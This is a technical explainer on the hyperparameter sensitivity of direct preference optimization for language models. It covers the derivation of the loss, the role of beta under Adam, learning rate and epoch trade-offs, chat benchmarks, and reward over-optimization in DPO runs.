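# Hyperparameter sensitivity of direct preference optimization and its length-normalized variants

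## Direct preference optimization and the settings it leaves open

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. The results depend a lot on settings the user has to pick. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model under a grid of settings. The best resulting model scored about 295 Elo points above the worst, enough to win about 85% of head-to-head comparisons, and the worst scored below the starting model.

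Such settings are hyperparameters: numbers that a person fixes before training, unlike the model's weights, which training adjusts. *Direct Preference Optimization*, by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, introduced the method in May 2023 and reported good results with "virtually no tuning" of them. But according to Lambert, in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, it took others until about the fall of 2023 to find data and settings with which DPO worked. The course's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, singles out "surprisingly low learning rates". The method then spread fast, to the chat model Zephyr in October 2023 and later to Tülu 2, Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B.

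### The starting model and the pairs

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. Natural logarithms give this sum in nats.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers first train it on example answers. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning, and the result is the SFT model. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) compared DPO with and without this stage, starting from the pretrained model Mistral 7B. The model scored 7.00 out of 10 on the chat test MT-Bench with supervised fine-tuning before DPO, and 4.76 with DPO alone. Without supervised fine-tuning, the model never properly learned the chat format and kept printing the markers that separate speakers.

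Preference training starts from the SFT model and uses preference pairs, each with a prompt x, a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. In one experiment, imitating good answers was no substitute for contrasting them with worse ones. Tunstall and colleagues ran a second round of supervised fine-tuning on the top-ranked answers alone, and the MT-Bench score fell from 6.64 to 6.19.

DPO also needs a reference policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the actions, which here is the model that writes the answers. The reference policy is a frozen copy of the starting model, and DPO measures every change against it.

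### From a reward to a loss on pairs

DPO grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has two stages. First, developers fit a separate reward model r(x, y) that scores answers in agreement with the preference pairs. Then they train the language model π to earn a high score without drifting far from the reference policy π_ref. In symbols, they maximize

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

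over prompts and over the answers that π writes. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average, over those same answers, of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. Beta (β) sets the price of parting.

This problem has an exact solution. For one prompt, dividing the objective by −β turns it into a quantity to minimize, the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − r(x, y)/β. Now define a new distribution that absorbs the reward:

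π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here the partition function Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. With this definition, the quantity to minimize becomes KL(π ‖ π\*) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π\*. So the best policy is the reference policy with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Nobody can compute it this way, because Z(x) sums over every text the model could write.

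Rafailov and colleagues read the equation backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log[π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, links rewards to preferences: the probability that y_w beats y_l is σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. Only the difference of the two rewards matters. Since both answers belong to the same prompt, both rewards contain the same term β · log Z(x), and it cancels. What remains is β times the log-ratio margin

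Δ = log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]

with the model in training, π, standing in for the unknown optimum. Making the observed preferences as probable as possible then means minimizing, on average over the pairs,

DPO loss = −log σ(βΔ)

Direct preference optimization needs no separate reward model and no sampling of answers during training. Writing the reward in terms of the policy does not restrict which preferences the model can express. Two reward functions that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt imply the same preferences and the same best policy, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that each such family has exactly one member of the form β · log(π/π_ref). But the equivalence with the original problem concerns the optimum, and a run of a few thousand steps with one pair per prompt may stop far from it. Where the run stops depends on settings that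 do not appear in the derivation.

### One pair in numbers

Suppose the reference policy gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −120 nats and the rejected one −110. After some training the model gives −118 and −113. The chosen answer has gained 2 nats and the rejected one has lost 3, so Δ = 2 − (−3) = 5. With β = 0.1 the loss is −log σ(0.5) = −log 0.622 = 0.474. At the first step, when the model and the reference policy are identical, Δ is 0 and the loss is log 2 = 0.693, whatever the value of β.

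In this example, the rejected answer's log-probability is still 5 nats higher than the preferred answer's. DPO lowers its loss by raising the preferred answer's log-probability relative to the rejected answer's, compared with their starting values, so the loss can fall while the rejected answer remains more probable.

The result is more troublesome if we subtract another 12 nats from both of the trained model's log-probabilities, making them −130 and −125. The margin is still 5 and the loss still 0.474, but the chosen answer is now about 22,000 times less probable than under the reference policy. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) attribute this freedom to shift both values to the cancelled partition function. In their example, a model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the only training pair ranks B above A.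 The probabilities of both A and B can fall, with the difference going to C, which nobody has rated.

Likelihood displacement, a fall in the probability of chosen answers, occurs in ordinary runs. The model card of Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora*, a later version of Zephyr, reports that β times each answer's log-ratio averaged −0.86 for chosen answers and −1.53 for rejected ones on an evaluation set. Both kinds of answer had become less probable on average, and the margin was positive, at 0.66, because the rejected answers had fallen further.

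The loss updates the model less strongly on pairs that the model already separates well. Each update pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected one's down with a strength of β · σ(−βΔ), which falls from 0.05 at the start of the example to 0.038 once Δ reaches 5. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with a loss that raises one probability and lowers the other without this weight. On summarization, the model trained with that loss produced long strings of the word "when".

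### The settings and their first defaults

Beta is the only hyperparameter inside the loss. The rest control how the optimizer, the algorithm that changes the weights, lowers that loss. The learning rate scales the size of each step. The batch size is the number of pairs that contribute to one step, and an epoch is one pass through all the pairs. A schedule varies the learning rate over the run, usually with a warmup from zero and often with a decay afterwards. These settings don't change the formula for Δ, but together they determine how large Δ becomes and how else the model changes during training.

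Two sets of defaults from 2023 became points of departure. Learning rates are in the usual shorthand, in which 5e-7 means 0.0000005.

| Setting | Original DPO | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.1 (0.5 for summarization) | 0.1 |
| Peak learning rate | 1e-6 | 5e-7 |
| Schedule | linear warmup over 150 steps | linear, with warmup over 10% of steps |
| Batch size | 64 | 32 |
| Epochs | none listed among the defaults | one to three; three for the final model |
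| Optimizer | RMSprop | AdamW, no weight decay |

The original defaults came from experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Rafailov and colleagues varied β from 0.05 to 5 in a controlled task where the model continued film reviews in a positive tone. For summaries of Reddit posts, they set β to 0.5 and said they had not meaningfully tuned it. DPO's summaries still beat the human-written references about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm. This is decent evidence that one untuned setting worked on this task, but little evidence of how a nearby setting, or the same one on another model, would have performed.

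Many people copied the Zephyr recipe, in which Tunstall and colleagues used a learning rate of 5e-7 for DPO, a fortieth of the 2e-5 they used for supervised fine-tuning. That difference may explain why newcomers would have started too high. With roughly 64,000 pairs and a batch size of 32, an epoch takes about 2,000 steps. The model ranked its training pairs perfectly after one epoch, which is normally a sign of overfitting, yet its best MT-Bench score came after three. Longer DPO training helped only if supervised fine-tuning had lasted one epoch; after more than that, it made the model worse.

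The later Zephyr version on the Hugging Face card uses a learning rate of 5e-6, ten times that of the paper. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the later version uses QLoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The early confidence that DPO needed little tuning had gone by the time Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, compared a range of preference losses and called tuning crucial for all of them, including DPO.

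### The data and the tests

Much of the work on these settings uses one dataset, *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). It has 63,967 prompts from six public sources, each answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from GPT-4 down to Pythia-12B. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The answers average 305 tokens. At that length, a shift of 0.01 nats per token changes an answer's log-probability by about 3 nats, as much as the rejected answer moved in the example above. Length-normalized DPO and SimPO, two variants of the method, use per-token averages instead.

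UltraFeedback contains scores, which must be converted into pairs for DPO. Tunstall and colleagues used the answer with the highest mean score as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three, rather than always taking the worst, to keep the pairs varied and the task hard. In the original description of DPO, the SFT model generates both answers, whereas UltraFeedback's answers come from other models. Meng and colleagues used the dataset unchanged in some experiments. In others, they kept only the prompts, sampled five new answers from the starting model, and paired the best with the worst according to a ranking model. These new pairs are close to on-policy data, meaning pairs generated by the model being trained.

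Papers on DPO often measure results with three chat benchmarks, all of which use a second language model as judge. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced the oldest, MT-Bench, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. It has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories from writing to mathematics, and papers on DPO usually report the judge's average grade from 1 to 10. GPT-4 as judge agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But when Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two similar answers and then swapped their order, its verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases. Language-model judges also tend to favour long answers.

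Length matters most for AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo writes the baseline answers and also judges whether another model's answers beat them; the win rate is how often they do. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) prompted GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or detailed, and its win rate against its own standard answers rose from 22.9% when concise to 64.3% when detailed. They correct for length with a logistic regression that predicts the verdict from three terms: which model wrote the answer, how difficult the instruction is, and the difference in length, scaled so that each further increase counts for less. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate. This reduces the gap between the concise and detailed prompts from 41 points to 10, so some sensitivity to length remains.

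Scores from the first AlpacaEval are not comparable with these because models there were compared against the much weaker text-davinci-003. Zephyr won 90.6% of those comparisons. A DPO model that Meng and colleagues trained from the same Mistral 7B, following Zephyr's pipeline, reached a length-controlled win rate of 15.1% on AlpacaEval 2.

Arena-Hard is meant to tell similar models apart. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models, and used a language model to filter for qualities such as specificity and the need for domain knowledge. Most of the 500 prompts they kept are technical problems. The judge compares each answer with one from an early GPT-4, in both orders. Among 20 leading models of early 2024, from several developers, Arena-Hard separated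 87.4% of pairs, meaning that their 95% confidence intervals did not overlap, compared with 83.2% for length-controlled AlpacaEval and 22.6% for MT-Bench. Models that differ only in β or learning rate tend to be more alike than these, and a difference of a tenth of a point on MT-Bench between two of them means very little.

Fixed-answer tests don't need a judge. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems for which a program can compare the model's final number with the correct one. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of about 500 prompts with 25 types of instruction that a program can verify, such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning a keyword at least three times. These checks don't measure how helpful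 or engaging an answer is, so a DPO setting that raises scores on them may well lower a judge's scores, or the reverse.

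## What beta controls

In the theory behind DPO, β is the weight on the penalty for KL divergence from the reference policy, so a higher β keeps the optimal policy closer to the reference. DPO training never computes that divergence. In the loss −log σ(βΔ), β only multiplies the log-ratio margin Δ. Whether a higher β keeps the trained model closer to its starting point therefore depends on how this scaling affects training over a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

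Software manuals tend to mix the two roles. The documentation of Ludwig, a machine learning library, describes a KL-divergence penalty "controlled by beta", though the loss contains no separate penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a page in the manual of the AI company Thinking Machines, describes β as preference strength, with higher values more conservative. This matches the theory, but a reader could easily take "strength" to mean more change rather than less. Notation also varies, so β values can't be compared across papers without checking the formula. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026), for example, puts 1/β in front of the KL divergence, so a higher β weakens the penalty.

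### The weight on each pair

The derivative of −log σ(βΔ) with respect to Δ is −β·σ(−βΔ), so an update weights each pair by β·σ(−βΔ). The factor β is the same for every pair, but σ(−βΔ) depends on the pair's Δ. It starts at 0.5, when Δ is 0, and shrinks as the model separates the two answers.

The factor σ(−βΔ) falls to 0.05, a tenth of its starting value, when βΔ = ln 19, or about 2.94. The table gives the margin Δ at which this happens for three values of β, and the full weight β·σ(−βΔ) at several margins.

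| β | Δ where σ(−βΔ) = 0.05 | Weight at Δ = 0 | Δ = 10 | Δ = 30 | Δ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 294 nats | 0.0050 | 0.0048 | 0.0043 | 0.0027 |
| 0.1 | 29 nats | 0.050 | 0.027 | 0.0047 | 0.000005 |
| 0.5 | 6 nats | 0.25 | 0.0033 | 0.0000002 | about 0 |

Raising β increases a pair's initial weight but makes that weight fall faster as the margin grows, from hardly at all when β is small. A pair starts with fifty times as much weight at β = 0.5 as at β = 0.01, but by a margin of 10 nats it has less weight at β = 0.5. For β = 0.1 and β = 0.01, the weights are equal at a margin of about 31 nats.

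If both answers have 305 tokens, the UltraFeedback average, the model can reach a Δ of 29 nats by raising the log-probability of every chosen token and lowering that of every rejected token by 0.05 nats, which changes each token's probability by about 5%. To reach 294 nats, it would have to multiply each chosen token's probability by 1.6 and divide each rejected token's by 1.6. Real changes are much less even. When Im and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, most tokens' log-probabilities moved by less than 2.5 nats, but the largest drop in an answer was typically about 10 nats. One such drop in a rejected answer adds about 10 nats to Δ, which is enough to take the pair out of training with β = 0.5 and is about a third of the 29 nats needed with β = 0.1.

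### Where the theory's guarantee gives way

Suppose many raters compare the same two answers and 90% of them prefer y_w. The average loss is then −0.9 · log σ(βΔ) − 0.1 · log σ(−βΔ), and it is lowest where σ(βΔ) = 0.9, which means

Δ = ln 9 / β

or about 22 nats for β = 0.1, 220 for 0.01 and 4.4 for 0.5. At this point each label for y_w pulls with a factor of 0.1 and each label against it with a factor of 0.9, so nine of one kind balance one of the other. In this case β does what the theory promises. Doubling it halves the distance between the best policy and the reference policy, as measured by Δ.

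Now suppose there is one label and nothing contradicts it. The loss is then just −log σ(βΔ), which falls from 0.051 at βΔ = 2.94 to 0.000045 at βΔ = 10 but never reaches zero, so a larger Δ always lowers the loss. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the best policy then gives the losing answer probability zero, however high β is. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer that always wins must have an infinitely higher reward, and the best policy depends on that reward difference divided by β, which is infinite for any β.

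Raters rarely agree perfectly, but preference data can show perfect agreement. If 80% of raters would prefer y_w, the right margin at β = 0.1 is ln 4 / 0.1, or about 14 nats. A dataset with a single verdict for the pair records a preference of 100%, and even three independent raters would all choose y_w about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Preference datasets usually have only one pair per prompt, and *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) also concludes that in that case the policy overfits regardless of the KL coefficient.

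Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues checked the argument on problems small enough to optimize fully. In one, a policy chose among three answers, and the data contained one comparison of each pair, with a clear overall winner. After 18,000 steps of Adam, DPO gave the winner a probability close to 1 at every regularization strength they tried. A policy with three parameters can reach its optimum in that many steps, but a language model that sees each pair once stops long before it does. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what DPO converges to, but not of where a normal training run ends.

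The argument treats every pair as separate, but a language model uses the same weights for all of them. A label on one prompt can therefore contradict a label on a similar prompt and limit how far Δ grows, which doesn't happen with a single pair. This may not help much on the training data, however. The Zephyr model of Tunstall and colleagues ranked all its training pairs correctly after one epoch, and once every Δ is positive, scaling them all up lowers the loss on every pair. Zephyr's chat scores didn't suffer, so the lack of an optimum doesn't necessarily do harm. But something other than β then has to stop the growth, in practice the learning rate, its decay and the number of steps.

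The older two-stage method has the same problem in principle, since a perfectly fitted reward model would also give infinite rewards. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that the problem is milder there because developers regularize the reward model and never fit it perfectly. DPO loses this protection because it skips the reward model.

Identity preference optimization (IPO) addresses this problem by replacing DPO's loss, −log σ(βΔ), with the squared distance between Δ and a finite target, 1/(2β). (β is τ in the original paper.) The target is 5 nats for β = 0.1 and 50 for β = 0.01, and the loss pulls Δ back if it exceeds the target. With a uniform reference policy and two answers, one of which is always preferred, IPO's best policy gives the preferred answer a probability of 62% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.1, while DPO's gives it 100% at both.

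A bounded margin still leaves room for drift, because Δ compares only two answers. In an appendix, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of three possible answers of which the data cover two. IPO then fixes the ratio between those two but does not constrain the third, so infinitely many policies are equally good. The same freedom lets the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers fall together in DPO. Results on language models are mixed. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), which proposes a rival loss, reports that training on unrelated preference data with either DPO or IPO lowered scores on common-sense and mathematics tests, and attributes this to a failure of KL regularization in both. Meng and colleagues tuned both losses and tested the resulting models on the word problems of GSM8K. Their Llama-3-Base model scored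 46.3% before this training, 38.7% after DPO and 22.7% after IPO. Mistral-Base started at 28.1% and fell to 21.8% with DPO but only to 27.1% with IPO.

### What Adam does to the scale

Nearly everyone trains with Adam or its variant AdamW, which largely cancel the factor β in front of σ(−βΔ). With plain gradient descent, this factor would act as a second learning rate, so increasing β tenfold would make the first steps ten times as large. The explanation below is a derivation from Adam's formula, not a measured result.

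For each weight in the model, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, and it moves the weight by

learning rate · m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient becomes ten times larger, m grows tenfold, v a hundredfold and √v tenfold, so the step stays the same. At the start of a DPO run every pair has Δ = 0 and σ(−βΔ) = 0.5. Going from β = 0.01 to β = 0.1 then multiplies every gradient by exactly ten, and the first step does not change. RMSprop, the optimizer in the original DPO experiments, also divides by √v and has the same property.

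β begins to matter when the margins spread out. If an easy pair has reached Δ = 40 and a hard one is still at Δ = 5, their factors at β = 0.1 are 0.018 and 0.38, so the hard pair counts 21 times as much. At β = 0.01 the factors are 0.40 and 0.49, and the hard pair counts only 1.2 times as much. On this account, β mainly determines which pairs continue to influence training. A high β shifts training toward pairs that the model still gets wrong or barely right, while a low β lets training keep widening margins that are already wide.

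As β approaches zero, the loss approaches log 2 − βΔ/2, which is linear in Δ, so every pair keeps the same weight throughout training. This is close to the unweighted loss that produced long strings of the word "when" in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments. A very small β is therefore safe only if the learning rate and number of steps limit training enough to prevent such degeneration.

The cancellation has limits. Many training programs clip gradients, shrinking any gradient whose norm exceeds a threshold. A larger β sends more batches over the threshold and so changes how much each batch counts. If the gradients are small enough to be comparable with ε, a lower β does shorten the steps. The argument also assumes a constant factor, but σ(−βΔ) changes during the run. With common settings, Adam's average of squared gradients reaches back about a thousand steps, while one epoch of UltraFeedback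 at a batch size of 128 takes only about 500. When many pairs lose their weight, √v still reflects the larger gradients from earlier, and the steps get smaller. A high β should therefore slow the later part of a run as well as change the direction of its updates. This is easy to check because, with everything else equal, plots of the average Δ for different values of β should coincide at first and then separate, with the highest β flattening first.

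### Where the best values lie

Meng and colleagues measured drift and quality at several values of β, starting from Mistral-Base, their 7-billion-parameter model with supervised fine-tuning on open chat data. They measured drift as the KL divergence from the reference policy on chosen answers that the model had not seen in training. A higher β reduced drift, more sharply for DPO than for SimPO. β restrained the model even though the loss has no finite optimum, because all the runs ended after one epoch, and by then the pairs in a high-β run had lost more of their weight. The measurement uses answers written by other models, so it may miss drift in the answers that the trained model itself would write.

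Lower values of β gave higher length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, despite the larger divergence. Meng and colleagues suggest that keeping a model close to a weak reference policy may not help it. They add in a footnote that a large value like β = 10 worked better in some settings, such as Llama-3-Instruct. They don't name the loss, but it was probably SimPO, which averages over tokens and normally uses values of 2 to 2.5. With DPO at β = 10, a pair's weight would fall to a tenth of its initial value once the margin reached just 0.3 nats.

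Hugging Face ran an early, wider comparison of DPO, IPO and KTO, described in the notes to its code, *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms*. KTO needs only a good or bad label for each answer. Each loss was run at ten values of β (0.01, and 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1) on two combinations of model and data: Zephyr's SFT model with UltraFeedback, and the chat model OpenHermes-2.5 with pairs from the OpenOrca dataset. All 60 runs used a fixed learning rate. Hugging Face included 0.01 because such a tiny value "can be effective" in some configurations.

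The grid's two weaknesses are that it has no point between 0.01 and 0.1, where the weighting of pairs changes a great deal, and that nine of its ten values are at or above the usual default. The same β also has a different effect in each loss. At β = 0.01, IPO pulls Δ towards 50 nats and holds it there, while DPO at 50 nats still pushes Δ up with a factor of 0.38, compared with 0.5 initially. Comparing losses at equal β would therefore mean little, and only the best result for each loss is informative. In the training tips in *Aligning LLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, Tunstall and Beeching recommend testing β from 0.01 to 1.0.

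That range is too narrow at the lower end. In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched seven values of β from 0.005 to 1.0 for four starting models, with one epoch and a batch size of 128. They fixed the learning rate at 6e-7 to compare values of β, then took the two best settings and tried four other learning rates. Two of the starting models were pretrained versions of Llama3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, which they fine-tuned on chat data and then trained on UltraFeedback's original pairs. The other two were the developers' Instruct versions, for which Pan and colleagues made new pairs from the models' own answers.

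| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2 before DPO | After DPO | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B-Base | 6.1% | 10.5% | 0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 18.6% | 24.8% | 0.005 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 19.0% | 36.3% | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.2% | 52.2% | 0.01 |

The percentages are length-controlled win rates. All four best values are below the 0.1 that the original DPO and Zephyr used. For both Base models, the best value is the lowest in the grid, so the true optimum may be lower still. That value is also half the lowest that Meng and colleagues tried for DPO. At β = 0.005, a pair with a margin of 50 nats still has a factor of 0.44, so these runs weighted nearly all pairs alike throughout training. Pan and colleagues list only the best settings, so it is unclear whether 0.01 or 0.05 would have done almost as well. Other sweeps, including the β runs for Tülu 3, report results for more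 values of β. Some newer methods adapt β during training.

These values apply to DPO with summed log-probabilities. Length normalization divides the log-ratios by the number of tokens, so the length-normalized variants need a much larger β.

### Do weak reference models call for a small beta?

The hypothesis of Meng and colleagues makes intuitive sense, because there is little point in staying near a poor reference policy. At first sight, the results in the table support it, since both Base models did best with the smallest β.

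The best β tracks the starting model's strength only loosely. Qwen2.5-7B-Base and Llama3.2-3B-Instruct start at almost the same win rate, 18.6% and 19.0%, yet their best values of β differ by a factor of ten. The strongest starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, does better with 0.01 than with the 0.05 that suits the much weaker Llama3.2-3B-Instruct. Measuring strength by Arena-Hard doesn't improve the fit, because it ranks the four starting models in the same order. The Base and Instruct models do differ consistently in their training data. The Base models learned from other models' answers and the Instruct models from their own, and the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers differed more in the data for the Base models. Any of these differences could change the best β.

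A better test keeps the starting model and the pairs fixed and changes only the reference policy. Pan and colleagues did this for another purpose. They trained a model with DPO or SimPO, then trained the original starting model with DPO, using the first trained model as the reference policy. This procedure, Pre-DPO, raised length-controlled win rates by 2.5 points on average. Extra training doesn't explain the gain, at least for the two Llama models. Two epochs of ordinary DPO gave 11.0% and 35.2%, against 12.5% and 39.3% for Pre-DPO with the same amount of training compute. With the stronger reference policies, the best β was higher in seven of eight cases and unchanged in the eighth. For Qwen2.5-7B-Base, it rose from 0.005 to 0.2.

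The hypothesis predicts this, but the weighting of pairs would also produce it. In ordinary DPO every pair begins with a factor of 0.5. In Pre-DPO the reference policy has already learned from the pairs, so Δ, which is measured against it, is not zero at the start. If the reference policy has gained 20 nats of margin over the starting model on one pair and lost 20 on another, the pairs begin with factors of 0.98 and 0.018 at β = 0.2, and training concentrates on the pair that the reference policy learned. At β = 0.005 the factors are 0.52 and 0.48, and the new reference policy makes almost no difference. The higher β may be needed just to use the information in the reference policy, whether or not staying close to that policy helps.

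Cho's *Continued musing on DPO* points out that β multiplies both the trained model's preference between the two answers and the reference policy's preference, and proposes a separate coefficient for each. Suppose the trained model's coefficient is 0.1. If the reference policy's coefficient is also 0.1, the sigmoid factor that weights each pair's gradient starts at 0.5. If the reference policy's coefficient is 0.2, the weight starts at 0.27 for a pair the reference policy gets wrong by 10 nats and at 0.73 for a pair it gets right by 10 nats. If the coefficient is zero, the wrong pair starts at 0.73 and the right pair at 0.27, so training concentrates on the model's mistakes. SimPO also leaves out the reference policy.

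Cho concludes that a heavy reference term keeps the model near its starting point by excluding most pairs from training. Part of that reasoning does not apply to DPO itself, because it relies on a simplified loss that is already zero when the model equals the reference policy. DPO's loss starts at log 2, with every pair at half its maximum weight. But the proposal would allow a cleaner experiment than any of those above, since one could vary the pull of the reference policy without changing how the pairs fade. Until someone runs that experiment, the claim about weak reference models is plausible but unproven. For now, a search that starts from a newly fine-tuned base model should include 0.005 and at least one value below it.

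## Learning rate and number of epochs

SimPO's loss contains no reference policy, so no term in it keeps the model close to its starting point. Meng and colleagues still measured a reasonably small KL divergence, and the first reason they give is a small learning rate. Learning rate also limits drift in DPO, where β alone does not stop the margins from growing, so learning rate and training length act as a second regularizer.

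### How far the weights move

With Adam, a weight whose gradient stays roughly constant moves by about one learning rate per step. The sum of the learning rates over all steps therefore roughly limits how far a weight can move. Zephyr's three epochs at a batch size of 32 take about 6,000 steps. The rate peaks at 5e-7 and averages half that over warmup and decay, so the sum is 0.0015. One epoch at a batch size of 128 takes about 500 steps, and with the same peak rate the sum is 0.000125, a twelfth as much.

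Gradients vary from batch to batch, and the random parts of the steps partly cancel. The consistent part of the movement grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the random part grows only with its square root. A run of 500 steps at a learning rate of 1e-6 has the same summed learning rate as a run of 2,000 steps at 2.5e-7, but the random part is about twice as large in the shorter run.

How far a model moves in one epoch depends on the batch size as well as the learning rate. Going from 32 pairs per batch to 128 cuts the number of steps to a quarter and halves the noise in each gradient. If noise dominates the gradient, Adam divides mostly by that noise, so halving it doubles the consistent part of each step, and the model moves half as far per epoch. If there is little noise, the step size stays the same and the model moves a quarter as far. By this estimate, the Zephyr recipe moves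 a model 6 to 12 times as far as one epoch at batch size 128 with the same learning rate.

### What can stand in for what

A simple model shows how far a shorter run can replace a higher β. Let D be the margin that a pair would reach if its weight never faded. D is proportional to the sum of the learning rates and, because Adam cancels the factor β at the start, it does not depend on β. The actual margin Δ grows more slowly as σ(−βΔ) falls from its initial 0.5:

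dΔ/dD = 2σ(−βΔ) = 2 / (1 + e^(βΔ))

Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^(βΔ) and integrating from zero gives

Δ + (e^(βΔ) − 1)/β = 2D

This assumes that pairs do not affect one another and that Adam's scaling stays fixed during the run, so the numbers are illustrations rather than predictions.

| β | Δ at D = 10 | D = 30 | D = 100 | D = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.8 nats | 28 | 79 | 167 |
| 0.1 | 7.9 nats | 17 | 29 | 40 |
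| 0.5 | 4.4 nats | 6.6 | 9.1 | 11 |

Tripling training from D = 100 to D = 300 adds 88 nats at β = 0.01 but only 2 at β = 0.5. Unlike a low β, a high β protects against training too long or with too high a learning rate.

The table also shows where a shorter run stops being a substitute for a higher β. A pair with D = 100 reaches 29 nats at β = 0.1, and it reaches the same margin at β = 0.01 with slightly under a third of the training. A harder pair that moves a tenth as fast reaches 7.9 nats after the longer run at β = 0.1, but only 3.1 after the shorter run at β = 0.01. Shortening the run limits the margins of easy pairs as much as raising β does, but it also lowers the margins of hard pairs.

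Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of epochs is a closer exchange, since it keeps the sum of the rates constant. As long as the steps are small, the model should follow nearly the same path. There are three ways for this to fail:

- Above some rate the steps become unstable, and fewer of them won't help. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), which used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model, reports spikes in the gradient at 5e-5. At 5e-6 the model learned too slowly to reach a good solution in three epochs.
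- In a second epoch the model meets pairs that it has already trained on, and it can lower the loss by memorizing them. A single epoch at twice the rate uses a fresh pair for every update.
- A checkpoint from the middle of a long run differs from the end of a short one. The short run has finished its decay, and its last, small steps average out some of the noise.

### When quality peaks

Reinforcement learning from human feedback can fail through over-optimization, where the model's score from the reward model keeps rising while the real quality of its answers stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's labels, optimized against it, and tracked the gold score.

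DPO over-optimizes even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC, whose loss is max(0, 1 − βΔ), using seven values of β for each method. Every run made one pass through 92,000 pairs with a learning rate of 5e-7 and a batch size of 128. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries of 256 unseen posts with summaries from the dataset.

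The win rates of the summaries rise and then fall as the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy increases. With 256 posts, a single win rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so small differences between runs mean little. But the same pattern appears for all three losses, and again for DPO and SLiC with another model, Gemma2-2b, trained on dialogue data.

When performance peaks matters most for choosing the number of epochs. In the runs with a low β, most models did best about 25% of the way through the epoch, and then win rates fell as the KL divergence kept growing. That point is about 180 steps in, and the first 150 steps were warmup. If the learning rate stayed constant after warmup, its sum over those 180 steps was only about 16% of its sum over the whole run. Overfitting in the usual sense can't explain the decline, because no model had seen any pair twice.

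To describe the curve, Rafailov and colleagues borrowed a formula from the 2022 work:

R = d · (a − b · log d), where d = √KL

R is now the win rate, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fit about as well, so the data support a rise and then a fall in win rate without establishing this particular equation.

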